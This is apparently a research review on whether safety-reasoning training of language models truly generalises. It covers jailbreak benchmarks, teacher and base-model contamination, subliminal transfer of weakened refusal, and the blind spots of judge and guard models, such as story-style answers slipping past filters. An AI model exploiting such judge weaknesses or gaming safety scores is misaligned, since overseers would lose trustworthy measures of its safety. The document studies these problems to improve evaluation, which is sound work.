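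The design starts from a suitable model, one with no earlier safety training that could explain its refusals. But removing one category from each set may have left related examples in place, since a request about an illegal act can also involve violence or cybercrime. The smaller model was trained only on prompts and revised answers, without the larger model's criticism that had shaped those answers. Some transfer between categories therefore happens without safety reasoning, so a good score on a new category is not by itself evidence that reasoning helped.

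An earlier test of a different defence supports the same conclusion. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains models to disrupt their own internal processing when they begin to produce harmful text. It measures how well the defence generalises across harm categories, averaging over six attacks, and finds it "relatively robust" to shifts between categories.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers a possible explanation, concluding that different types of harm share a mechanism inside the model. To test this, the researchers pruned a model (removed some of its weights) using AdvBench requests from one harm category, then tested it on HEx-PHI requests from another. They kept only training requests that belonged to the first category and not the second, and checked them by hand. They also removed test requests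 that belonged to the first category. Experiments that withhold a harm category from safety reasoning training could use the same two-way check.

However, models also represent individual kinds of harm separately. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) examines what remains of a category's signal after removing its overlap with general harmfulness. If $h_c$ is the internal direction for category $c$ and $g$ is the direction for harm in general, the remainder can be written as

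$$r_c = h_c - \frac{h_c \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

The researchers found that these remainders can also carry information about harm and cause refusals, though the effect on refusals varied across the three models they studied. Training on one category might therefore help with others through the shared signal $g$ but fail to teach some of what is specific to those other categories.

A controlled experiment would need to measure how much of the benefit survives when a category is missing. Let $S_0$ be the safe rate on that category before training, $S_{\text{full}}$ the rate after training on all categories, and $S_{\text{held}}$ the rate after training without it. The share of the gain that carries over is

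$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{held}} - S_0}{S_{\text{full}} - S_0}$$

If the three rates were 40%, 90% and 75%, $\rho$ would be 0.7. Safety reasoning generalises better across categories if $\rho$ is higher with reasoning than without it. The researchers would have to withhold the category's policy along with its requests and keep the number of training examples the same. They would also need harmless questions from the withheld category to check whether the model had simply learned to refuse more.

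Most benchmarks have too few requests per category to estimate a model's safety rate in each one precisely. If a model responds safely to eight of JailbreakBench's ten requests in a category, the 95% confidence interval for its safety rate is roughly 49% to 94%. With 40 safe responses out of 50, StrongREJECT's minimum category size, the interval is 67% to 89%.

### Alarm words as a shared feature

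Training and test requests can also share similar wording, even when they concern different harms. Many benchmark requests contain words such as "steal" or phrases such as "without getting caught" that make their purpose obvious. A model that learned to refuse requests with this wording could do well on a new category without recognising the harm in it. The wording is part of the formulaic style that also makes many AdvBench requests near-duplicates.

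Golchin and Wetter found that refusals drop sharply when these alarm words are absent. The concern is older than reasoning-based safety training. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, found that models of the time, including GPT-4, often answered natural-sounding prompts that were close in meaning to ones they refused. These results don't show how a model trained on safety reasoning would behave, but they are reasons to doubt that refusing a benchmark's requests means recognising the intent behind them.

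*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Its researchers sorted existing prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they sounded alarming, with 120 prompts in each of the four groups. A harmful prompt counted as alarming if it contained a word from a fixed list. Only 54 harmless prompts met that standard, so the researchers filled the harmless but alarming group with XSTest's safe questions, which sound harmful but do not all contain a listed word. They had registered the design in advance. If $h$ and $w$ equal 1 for harmful content and for alarming language, and 0 otherwise, their model of the probability of refusal $p$ was

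$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + 5.12\,h + 2.20\,w$$

Harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167, and alarming language multiplied them by about nine.

The findings are compatible because the researchers define alarm language differently. The fixed list covers words in eight areas, such as weapons and drugs. One harmful prompt counted as free of alarm words even though the user states the intent openly, asking how best to "destroy" the boss's car. Golchin and Wetter also count phrases that sound suspicious only in context. A model may recognize a harmful request without the listed words and still depend on the user stating the harm openly.

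Testing a model on harmless requests can reveal half of this problem. When Chao and colleagues used PAIR against Llama 2, the attack failed on all 100 of JailbreakBench's harmful requests, an apparently excellent safety result, but Llama 2 also refused more than 60% of the harmless counterparts. Vicuna, another open model, refused 9% of them.

Wang and colleagues followed a similar idea when they later added harmless examples to STAR-1. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests, keeping a similar structure or wording but changing the aim. For example, it turned a request about emailing a boss a link to a virus into a question about emailing the boss a link to computer security tips. Such examples teach a model that a request can resemble a harmful one and still be harmless, but they don't teach it that a harmful request can be phrased in ordinary words.

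Alarm language also affects how we can interpret experiments that withhold a harm category from training. Removing the drug category may remove words about drugs, but "illegally" and "without getting caught" can appear in requests about almost any crime. These shared phrases could partly explain the transfer that Del Pinal and colleagues found. To check, researchers could report results on the withheld category separately for harmful and harmless requests, each with and without alarm language.

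## Teacher and base models that may already know the benchmarks

A student model can have an advantage on a test even if its training set shares no requests, disguises or harm categories with that test. The teacher model may have had safety training on similar attacks, so its answers show the student how to handle them. The base model's pretraining data or a previous round of safety training may also have included the benchmark.

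Suppose a developer has trained a teacher to refuse the fake-charity request inside role-plays. Given a different role-play, the teacher may write that a fictional frame does not change what the user wants. A student that learns to write the same sentence benefits from the attacks used to train the teacher, though those attacks appear in neither the student's training prompts nor the test.

### SafeChain and its control

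The SafeChain experiment of February 2025 used two teachers on the same prompts, so it looks like a natural test of how much the teacher matters. Jiang and colleagues started with 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts, 12,500 of each of four kinds. They had R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason, answer each prompt five times. They kept the prompts for which all five answers passed Llama Guard, and picked one of the five at random. The final 40,000 examples consist of 11,056 plain harmless prompts, 11,056 disguised harmless ones, 8,591 plain harmful ones and 9,297 disguised harmful ones. Lee and colleagues name the full-size R1 as the teacher, but the SafeChain paper names R1-70B.

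These counts offer some evidence about the unknown source of SafeChain's WildJailbreak test prompts. R1-70B answered safely all five times on at least 74% of the disguised harmful training prompts, but on only 52% of the 50 test prompts that the researchers also sampled five times. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap. If the sampling settings were the same, the test prompts were harder than the training prompts, which suggests that they came from WildJailbreak's separate evaluation set.

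The control set pairs the same 40,000 prompts with GPT-3.5 answers that contain no reasoning. The table gives safe rates as percentages, along with scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Model | Safety training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | None | 36.4 | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| R1-7B | SafeChain | 53.4 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| R1-7B | Control | 95.2 | 96.8 | 14.5 |
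| R1-8B | None | 46.6 | 48.8 | 40.4 |
| R1-8B | SafeChain | 62.3 | 62.8 | 40.5 |
| R1-8B | Control | 98.1 | 97.2 | 17.4 |

The control made both models much safer but much worse at programming. Jiang and colleagues attribute the safety gain to the strict moderation policies of the teacher, GPT-3.5.

R1-70B's own scores fit that explanation. It responded safely to 55.3% of StrongREJECT prompts and 67.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, and the SafeChain students scored close to those levels even though the filter had removed every answer that Llama Guard flagged. Lee and colleagues later trained Qwen3 models on SafeChain. The harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT rose from 8.3% to 41.2% for the 4B model and from 4.5% to 39.0% for the 8B model, towards R1-70B's 44.7%. The two smallest Qwen3 models fit the explanation less well. One rose from 36.1% to 57.5%, past the teacher's rate, and the other started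 above the teacher's rate and rose further.

Fine-tuning on any outside text might also weaken a model's earlier safety training. Lee and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B answer SafeChain's prompts itself and applied the same five-out-of-five filter. Before training, the model averaged 19.6% across three harmfulness tests and one test of refusing harmless prompts, where lower is better. Training on its own answers raised the average to 21.3%, while training on SafeChain's data, which R1-70B wrote, raised it to 29.4%. R1-70B's answers therefore raised the average about eight points more than the model's own, although other training settings may also have differed.

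### Why the control cannot separate the teacher from the format

Because the control differs from SafeChain in both teacher and format, its lead combines two unknown effects:

$$S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{SafeChain}} = \Delta_{\text{teacher}} + \Delta_{\text{format}}$$

For R1-7B the lead is 41.8 points on StrongREJECT and 35.6 on WildJailbreak. Any split between the two effects fits these results.

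The format alone could account for most of it. Jiang and colleagues also tested the models without safety training but with an empty reasoning section, which forced them to answer immediately. R1-7B's safe rate rose to 99.7% on StrongREJECT, above the control's, and to 89.2% on WildJailbreak, 7.6 points below the control's. R1-8B's rose to 99.7% and 96.8%, both within two points of the control's. Some of this rise comes from the scoring, since a response with no reasoning can't be penalized for unsafe reasoning.

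There may be a third difference. Jiang and colleagues may have used the refusals that come with WildJailbreak, which GPT-3.5 wrote for the plain requests. If so, GPT-3.5 never had to recognize a disguised harmful request, whereas R1-70B answered the disguised prompts.

A full crossing would combine each teacher with each format:

| Teacher | Reasoning and answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| **R1-70B** | SafeChain | Missing: SafeChain with its reasoning deleted |
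| **GPT-3.5** | Missing: GPT-3.5 writes reasoning before its answer | The control |

The first missing set would be easy to make, because the examples already exist. The second is harder, since GPT-3.5 was not built to reason at length. Two newer models that can each answer with or without reasoning would make better teachers. Both should see the same version of every prompt, and all four training sets should contain only prompts that both teachers answered safely. The researchers would also need to repeat each training run and score final answers separately from the reasoning. They could then calculate whether the benefit of reasoning depends on its author:

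$$\big(S_{A,\text{reasoning}} - S_{A,\text{answer}}\big) - \big(S_{B,\text{reasoning}} - S_{B,\text{answer}}\big)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two teachers. A value near zero would mean that reasoning helps equally whichever of them writes it.

Lee and colleagues ran parts of such a design. When they kept the teacher fixed and removed the reasoning from refusals, the average over their four tests worsened from 29.5% to 44.4% for R1-7B and from 19.1% to 33.7% for R1-8B. Reasoning therefore helped these models, whereas the SafeChain control seems to show the opposite. For the smallest Qwen3 model, though, removing the reasoning improved the average slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%.

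They also swapped teachers of similar size while keeping the reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model improved by 14.3 points when it learned from Qwen3-1.7B's answers and by 8.0 points when it learned from its own. Qwen3-1.7B was safer before training, so the larger gain seems to come from the teacher. No study has yet varied both the teacher and the reasoning on the same prompts.

### What the student could already do

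The results with reasoning switched off are also relevant to the base model's earlier exposure to the benchmark. Researchers usually account for this exposure by subtracting the model's score before training from its score afterwards. This corrects only for knowledge the model was already using. If a model can refuse an attack but complies after reasoning, training can restore the refusals without teaching it anything about the attack.

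The next table gives safe rates for Jiang and colleagues' models before STAR-1 training, with reasoning off, and after it, with reasoning on. Each cell lists the percentage for StrongREJECT first, then WildJailbreak.

| Model size | No safety training, reasoning off | After STAR-1, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 95.2 / 92.8 | 93.3 / 84.8 |
| 7 billion | 99.7 / 89.2 | 99.0 / 87.6 |
| 8 billion | 99.7 / 96.8 | 100.0 / 92.8 |
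| 14 billion | 99.7 / 97.6 | 100.0 / 92.8 |
| 32 billion | 99.7 / 98.8 | 100.0 / 93.6 |

On WildJailbreak, every model was safer with reasoning off and no safety training than it was after STAR-1. However, the two research groups may have used different sets of 250 prompts, and a model that answers without reasoning may also refuse more harmless requests. STAR-1 is still useful because it lets a model reason and stay safe. But the student could have made its gains on these tests without learning to recognise new attacks, because it already had the ability to refuse most of the prompts, either from the base model or from DeepSeek's fine-tuning.

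Methods that train a model on its own answers rely on what the model already knows. Lee and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes the student model has kept safety knowledge from earlier training. With no outside teacher, they cut Qwen3-4B's harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT from 8.3% to 0.3%. The model had outside help from the filter and from an added instruction that identified each harmful prompt as harmful and told the model to refuse it. But it wrote the safety reasoning itself, so earlier training probably supplied much of the knowledge it needed.

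### Seven teachers on the same prompts

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, from April 2026, has the widest comparison of teachers. The researchers used seven reasoning models to write training answers for six students, some of them larger than their teachers. They took prompts from the 41,000 left after STAR-1's deduplication, gave every teacher the same policies, and filtered the answers with Llama Guard. The teacher was therefore the main thing that varied for each student, though the filter would have removed different examples for each teacher. The researchers report no overlap between the training and test prompts.

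The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT in per cent for four of the teachers. The paper gives no starting score for Gemma.

| Student | Before training | R1-Qwen 1.5B | R1-Llama 8B | R1-Llama 70B | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 55.2 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.8 | 15.9 | 12.7 | 14.0 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.9 | 12.7 | 8.9 | 45.0 | 20.4 |
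| Gemma 3 1B | – | 16.6 | 30.5 | 15.6 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7 | 13.0 | 22.6 | 24.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.7 | 9.9 | 4.4 | 19.8 | 44.4 |

The choice of teacher could determine whether training made the student more or less vulnerable to attack. Attacks on the Llama student succeeded 24.9% of the time before training, 8.9% after it learned from one R1 model, and 45.0% after it learned from another. These changes are much larger than the six or seven points by which a second sample from the same student sometimes differed.

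Larger teachers gave safer answers on the training prompts but did not reliably produce safer students. Four of the six students were safer after learning from the smallest teacher than from the 70-billion-parameter one, but the smallest teacher also reduced ability. The largest student solved 44% of a set of school mathematics problems after learning from it and 87% after learning from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. QwQ was the worst teacher for five of the six students, although Jiang and colleagues had found that an earlier preview of it responded safely to 97.1% of StrongREJECT prompts. A student's safe rate does not depend only on its teacher's, so the match between the safe rates of R1-70B and its SafeChain students may be partly a coincidence.

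The differences between teachers persisted after reinforcement learning, but the teachers did not always rank in the same order. For the Llama student, the attack success rate rose from 8.9% to 28.1% with the 8-billion-parameter teacher and fell from 28.1% to 14.0% with the 32-billion-parameter teacher.

The students did not learn consistency from their teachers. When the researchers sampled eight responses per prompt, many of the prompts that had led to an unsafe answer led to a safe one more than half the time. In one example, the prompt placed a request about a virus inside a science-fiction story. The student refused in one sample, but in another it went through the policies and concluded that the fiction made the request harmless.

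The researchers trace the unsafe responses to the base model. They measured how far the trained model $G_{\text{FT}}$ had moved from the base model $G_{\text{base}}$ in predicting each token $t_l$ (a word or part of one) of a prompt and response of length $L$:

$$\overline{D} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\big(G_{\text{FT}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\,\Vert\,G_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\big)$$

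Unsafe responses had lower values, so the two models' predictions were closer on them. The models' internal representations at the last token were also more alike on these responses. The researchers then sampled eight responses and chose the one whose representation was least like the base model's. This cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. The sampling method produced these reductions, so they aren't evidence about the teachers. The same method changed little on ordinary instruction-tuned models.

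There is good evidence that students keep unsafe habits, but the link between those habits and the base model is partly a result of how it is measured. Training added refusals and policy reasoning, so a response without them will look more like what the base model would have written.

Other studies support part of this. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether an 8-billion-parameter R1 model refused depended heavily on the opening sentence of its reasoning, and that another student of the same teacher showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that students may copy the form of deliberation without its full function. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) tested R1-7B with two large teachers and with its own answers, and attack success rates were much lower with either teacher. This result conflicts with Lee and colleagues' case for self-generated data, but not with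 the April study, because two strong teachers are too few to show that a teacher's strength always helps.

Student models can also inherit a teacher's faults, but they don't always. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that a model distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly every harmless instruction, but the student trained from it did not do the same.

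### Hidden transfer through unrelated data

The teacher's influence described so far is visible in its answers. In subliminal learning, however, a student picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. In the original experiment, a model prompted to like owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls. If safety knowledge spread this way, reading the training answers would not reveal it.

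König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested refusal directly. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse by altering its internal activity, had it answer harmless prompts, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the answers. They compared the student with a control trained on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. At the strongest setting, attack success on JailbreakBench was 60% for the Qwen2.5 student and 6% for its control. For Llama 2 it was 33% and 2%. The share of the teacher's damage that reached the Qwen student was

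$$\tau = \frac{60 - 6}{92 - 4} \approx 0.61$$

where 92% and 4% are the teacher's attack success rates with and without the alteration. At a milder setting, attacks succeeded against the Llama teacher 45% of the time but against its student only 5%.

This shows that a teacher's harmless answers can pass on a loss of safety to the model trained on them, but not that they can pass on resistance to a particular attack, which would inflate a held-out test. König and colleagues also did not test a random alteration of the same strength as a control, so some of the loss may come from altering the teacher in any way.

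In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing the transfer of specific knowledge. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher generated. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on prompts with men's names. A rule for refusing one kind of attack would have the same conditional form.

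The conditions for this transfer mostly do not hold in safety training. The student that acquired the French rule learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities over 90,000 number sequences. Training on the written text alone took 4.5 million sequences. When Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher an arbitrary numerical function, the student learned part of it from the probabilities but only the answer format from text alone. SafeChain has 40,000 written examples and STAR-1 has 1,000.

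Subliminal learning also requires the teacher and student to have a common origin. The owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), which found transfer through faithful paraphrases, reports mixed results across different models. SafeChain's teacher was built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while R1-7B was built on Qwen2.5-Math and R1-8B on a separately trained Llama model, so subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for SafeChain's results. It is more plausible in the April study, where some teachers and students share a base model.

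Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. A forum post from July 2026 replies in its title that the effect occurs at every size of LoRA, given enough data and the right learning rate. In any case, safety training hardly needs hidden signals, because the teacher's answers openly show how to respond to an attack.

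### What outsiders can check

| Question | Check from outside | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Could the teacher already handle the test? | Run the teacher on the test prompts | Where the ability came from |
| Did the teacher pass on knowledge of an attack? | Search its written reasoning for descriptions of the attack | Habits that the teacher never states |
| Could the student already refuse? | Test it before training, with reasoning on and off | Whether it had met these exact prompts |
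| Could the base model have met the benchmark? | Compare release dates | Whether it did, if the benchmark came first |
| Did it meet the benchmark? | Search the pretraining data | The answer for models with closed data |

The last check is possible for a fully open model such as OLMo, but not for the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models in most of these experiments. R1-7B could also have seen StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak in training, because both were public before its base model, Qwen2.5, appeared in September 2024. Outsiders also can't see which attacks DeepSeek or OpenAI used in the safety training of their own models.

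When a model's training data are not public, researchers can compare its performance on published prompts and new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) did this for ten models that screen prompts for harm and reports a drop in performance of 57.2% on new prompts. It treats the drop as a possible sign of contamination. The new prompts may also have been harder, so a convincing comparison would use two sets that are equally difficult for a model that predates the benchmark.

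A base model's score may also fail to show what it has learned. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took one partly trained OLMo model and continued its pretraining on different kinds of text, 500 million tokens each. They trained one version on safety text, with harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers, and another on ordinary web pages. After identical instruction tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. The same further training on general preferences then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web version and 24.0 in the safety version.

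Two base models can therefore start with equal scores and respond differently to the same training because their earlier training data differed. Lu and colleagues also show how easily test prompts can end up in training data, since the sources of their safety text shared prompts with BeaverTails, one of their refusal tests. They removed the overlapping prompts before calculating the figures above.

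The experiment is only indirect evidence about exposure to jailbreak benchmarks. It used a one-billion-parameter model, plain requests and no safety reasoning, and the effect nearly vanished when the same amount of safety text came after much longer pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) found more directly that attacks succeeded less often against base models with safety data in their pretraining, before any safety tuning. No published test appears to measure whether the base models behind SafeChain or STAR-1 had seen the benchmarks, or how much that changed their results. Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning on HarmBench suggests the effect could be large.

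### One model family in several roles

The risks add up if one family of models writes the attacks, writes the training answers and judges the results. The attacks would use the family's usual tricks, the teacher would probably recognise them, and the judge might miss the same harms as the teacher. A student could then score well by learning the patterns that one family associates with attacks.

None of the experiments above fully matches this arrangement. In SafeChain, the teacher was built on a Llama model, and Llama Guard both filtered the answers and scored the test, but GPT-4 and Mixtral wrote the disguises. The shared model family gave SafeChain no visible advantage, since the control with GPT-3.5's answers scored far higher under the same judge. The student built on Llama also didn't clearly gain more than the one built on Qwen. The Llama student gained 15.7 points on StrongREJECT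 and 14.0 on WildJailbreak, while the Qwen student gained 17.0 and 11.6.

Yong and Bach's test of STAR-1 data on WildJailbreak mostly used OpenAI models. GPT-4 helped write the attacks, GPT-4o chose the training examples and GPT-5 scored the results, but the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the training answers. The easiest way to test for a model-family effect would be to rescore the stored responses with another developer's judge, which needs no new training. Generating new attacks with a model from another family would take more work, and changing the teacher would take the most, because the training set would have to be rebuilt.

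## Judge models that filter the training data and score the test

When the same judge model filters the training data and scores the test, its mistakes can affect the training data without showing up in the test score. The judge removes the teacher's answers that it classifies as unsafe, but the kinds of unsafe answer it tends to miss stay in the training set, and the student may learn to write similar ones. If the student gives such answers in the test, the judge again counts them as safe.

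Two error rates describe a judge. The miss rate $m$ is the share of unsafe responses that it marks as safe, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of safe responses that it marks as unsafe. If the true share of unsafe responses is $u$, the reported share is

$$r = u(1-m) + (1-u)f$$

A fall in $r$ can therefore mean that the model has become safer, that the judge misses more harmful responses, or that the judge raises fewer false alarms.

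### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a judge misses 5% of unsafe answers in plain prose and 60% of unsafe answers in story form, and never flags a safe answer. A teacher writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are unsafe, half in each style. After the judge filters them, 5 unsafe plain answers and 60 unsafe stories remain. The unsafe share of the training set falls from 20% to 7.5%, but almost all the remaining unsafe answers are stories.

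Now suppose that training moves the student towards stories without making it any safer. The table shows 1,000 test responses before and after.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, plain prose | 360 | 160 |
| Unsafe, story form | 40 | 240 |
| **True unsafe share** | **40%** | **40%** |
| Unsafe responses that the judge catches | 358 | 248 |
| Judge's overall miss rate | 10.5% | 38% |
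| **Reported unsafe share** | **35.8%** | **24.8%** |

The reported share falls by 11 points although the true share stays the same. The judge is as accurate on each style as before, but the student now writes more in the style that the judge misses more often. A real student might instead learn from the 800 safe answers and improve, and the reported share alone would not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

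### Which experiments close the loop

In SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues used Llama Guard both to filter the training data and to score the test, and Wang, Qin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 for both. STAR-1 used GPT-4o to filter its examples and Llama Guard to score the trained models, so an unsafe habit that got past GPT-4o would stay hidden only if Llama Guard missed it too. In their test of STAR-1 data, Yong and Bach used GPT-5 as the scorer. GPT-5 is a different model from GPT-4o but comes from the same developer, so the two may share weaknesses.

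SafeChain's rule that all five answers to a prompt must pass gives only partial protection against Llama Guard's errors. If Llama Guard missed each unsafe answer independently 23% of the time, five unsafe answers would all pass only 0.06% of the time. But if it consistently misses one kind of unsafe answer, all five can pass.

### SafeChain's check of its judge

Jiang and colleagues chose Llama Guard after a pilot study. They gave 60 StrongREJECT requests to six reasoning models and labelled the 360 responses by hand as safe, unsafe or unsure. They dropped the 88 unsure cases and compared four judges on the other 272.

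The paper reports each judge's accuracy, its correlation with the human labels, and its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms. It does not list the two kinds of error separately, but only one set of whole numbers fits all three measures for all four judges:

| Judge | Accuracy | Missed, of 128 unsafe | False alarms, of 144 safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 88.2% | 29 (23%) | 3 (2%) |
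| HarmBench's judge | 80.9% | 51 (40%) | 1 (1%) |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 80.5% | 33 (26%) | 20 (14%) |
| Matching refusal phrases | 70.2% | 69 (54%) | 12 (8%) |

These counts assume that the F1 score was calculated with "unsafe" as the class to detect. If "safe" were the class to detect, Llama Guard would have flagged many more responses in the pilot than it did in the main tests of the same six models.

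Llama Guard was the best of the four, but it passed almost a quarter of the unsafe responses. Nearly all its errors were misses like these, which stay hidden when the same judge filters the training data and scores the test.

Jiang and colleagues then used Llama Guard to score StrongREJECT, the benchmark on which they had chosen it. The pilot also included R1-7B and R1-8B, the two models they later trained. Llama Guard judged 20 more responses correctly than the next-best judge, a lead that is probably too large to be luck. It may still be less accurate elsewhere, since the pilot contained no WildJailbreak prompts and no responses from models trained on SafeChain. In the main tests, Llama Guard also had to score ambiguous responses like the 88 that the pilot left out.

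### Changes in style and jailbroken responses

Safety training changes how a model writes, and style alone can change a judge's miss rate. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses from a public JailbreakBench collection, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. Human annotators gave the rewritten responses almost exactly the same labels as the originals. The judges' miss rates changed more:

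| Judge | Original | News style | Story style |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 50% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard (Ai2) | 2% | 2% | 12% |

With 50 unsafe responses, each one counts for two percentage points, so the small differences mean little, but the rise for HarmBench's judge is large enough to matter. A student model that learned to answer in stories could get a better safety score from that judge without being safer, as in the illustration above. Llama Guard 3 did not have this weakness, which is some reassurance about experiments that rely on it.

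Llama Guard's 4% here is far below its 23% in the SafeChain pilot. The pilot's responses contained long reasoning, which may be harder to judge, but the labellers and possibly the version of Llama Guard also differed. Eiras and colleagues note that every judge except HarmBench's came out after the JailbreakBench collection and may have been trained on it or on similar data. Overlap between training and test data can therefore inflate a judge's measured accuracy, as it can a student's safe rate.

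*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on the output of actual attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 100 HarmBench requests, plain and under four kinds of jailbreak, against four open models. Its researchers kept the responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful and collected 6,642 human labels for them. People considered 5,205 of these responses harmless, so about 78% of the judge's alarms were false. (The paper attaches its two percentages to the wrong counts, but its breakdown by severity shows that most responses were harmless.)

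The researchers then tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's, on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. HarmBench's judge correctly judged 45% of the responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain requests, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

These figures are not comparable with the 88.2% from SafeChain's pilot. The sample contains only responses that one judge had already flagged, which leaves out most of the clear refusals that any judge would get right. It also gives little information about missed harmful responses, because nobody labelled the responses that the StrongREJECT judge had passed.

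False alarms can distort a training result too. Suppose a model often gives rambling answers that sound compliant but contain nothing harmful, and the judge flags many of them. If training replaces these answers with clear refusals, the reported attack success rate falls even though the original answers were harmless. The number of attempts also matters. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variants of each request, had the highest reported success rate in one of the audit's comparisons and the lowest after correction for false alarms.

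### Guard models on public and new prompts

Guard models, which screen prompts or responses for harm, offer a way to check whether a judge depends on familiar benchmarks. The November 2025 study *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compared their accuracy on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Its 57.2-point drop belongs to the worst-affected model. The paper gives the gap for nine of its ten models:

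| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap (points) | Harmful prompts caught: public | Harmful prompts caught: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
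| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |

The last two columns are not in the paper but were calculated from its totals. They matter because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore scores much higher on the public set than on the new one, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both.

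This explains the whole gap for Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, but not the gaps for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard or Granite Guardian 3.3, which caught more than 80% of the harmful public prompts and half or fewer of the new ones. These guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but the new prompts were also designed to be harder, since many present the request as ordinary business or research.

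The study tested guards on prompts alone, so it is indirect evidence about the judges in training experiments. A judge that scores a response has more information, since the response may contain the harmful material or a refusal.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a student because of which model wrote the student's training answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 general prompts. They trained copies of a student on each set of answers, then had the three models judge the students against one another.

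Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A_i$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The leakage score for a pair of models is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

If two judges give a student an average win rate of 50%, a score of 23.6% means that its own teacher gives it about 62% and the other judge about 38%. The score depended on how closely the judge and the teacher were related:

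| Relation between teacher and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures come from comparisons between GPT and Gemini models, and the effect is not universal. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero even though each judge had taught one of the students.

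The judges could not reliably identify their own students' responses, which suggests they were responding to style without recognising its source. Rewriting the responses to remove their style lowered the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score was also higher after fine-tuning on the teacher's answers (23.6%) than after training on the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers (5.2%).

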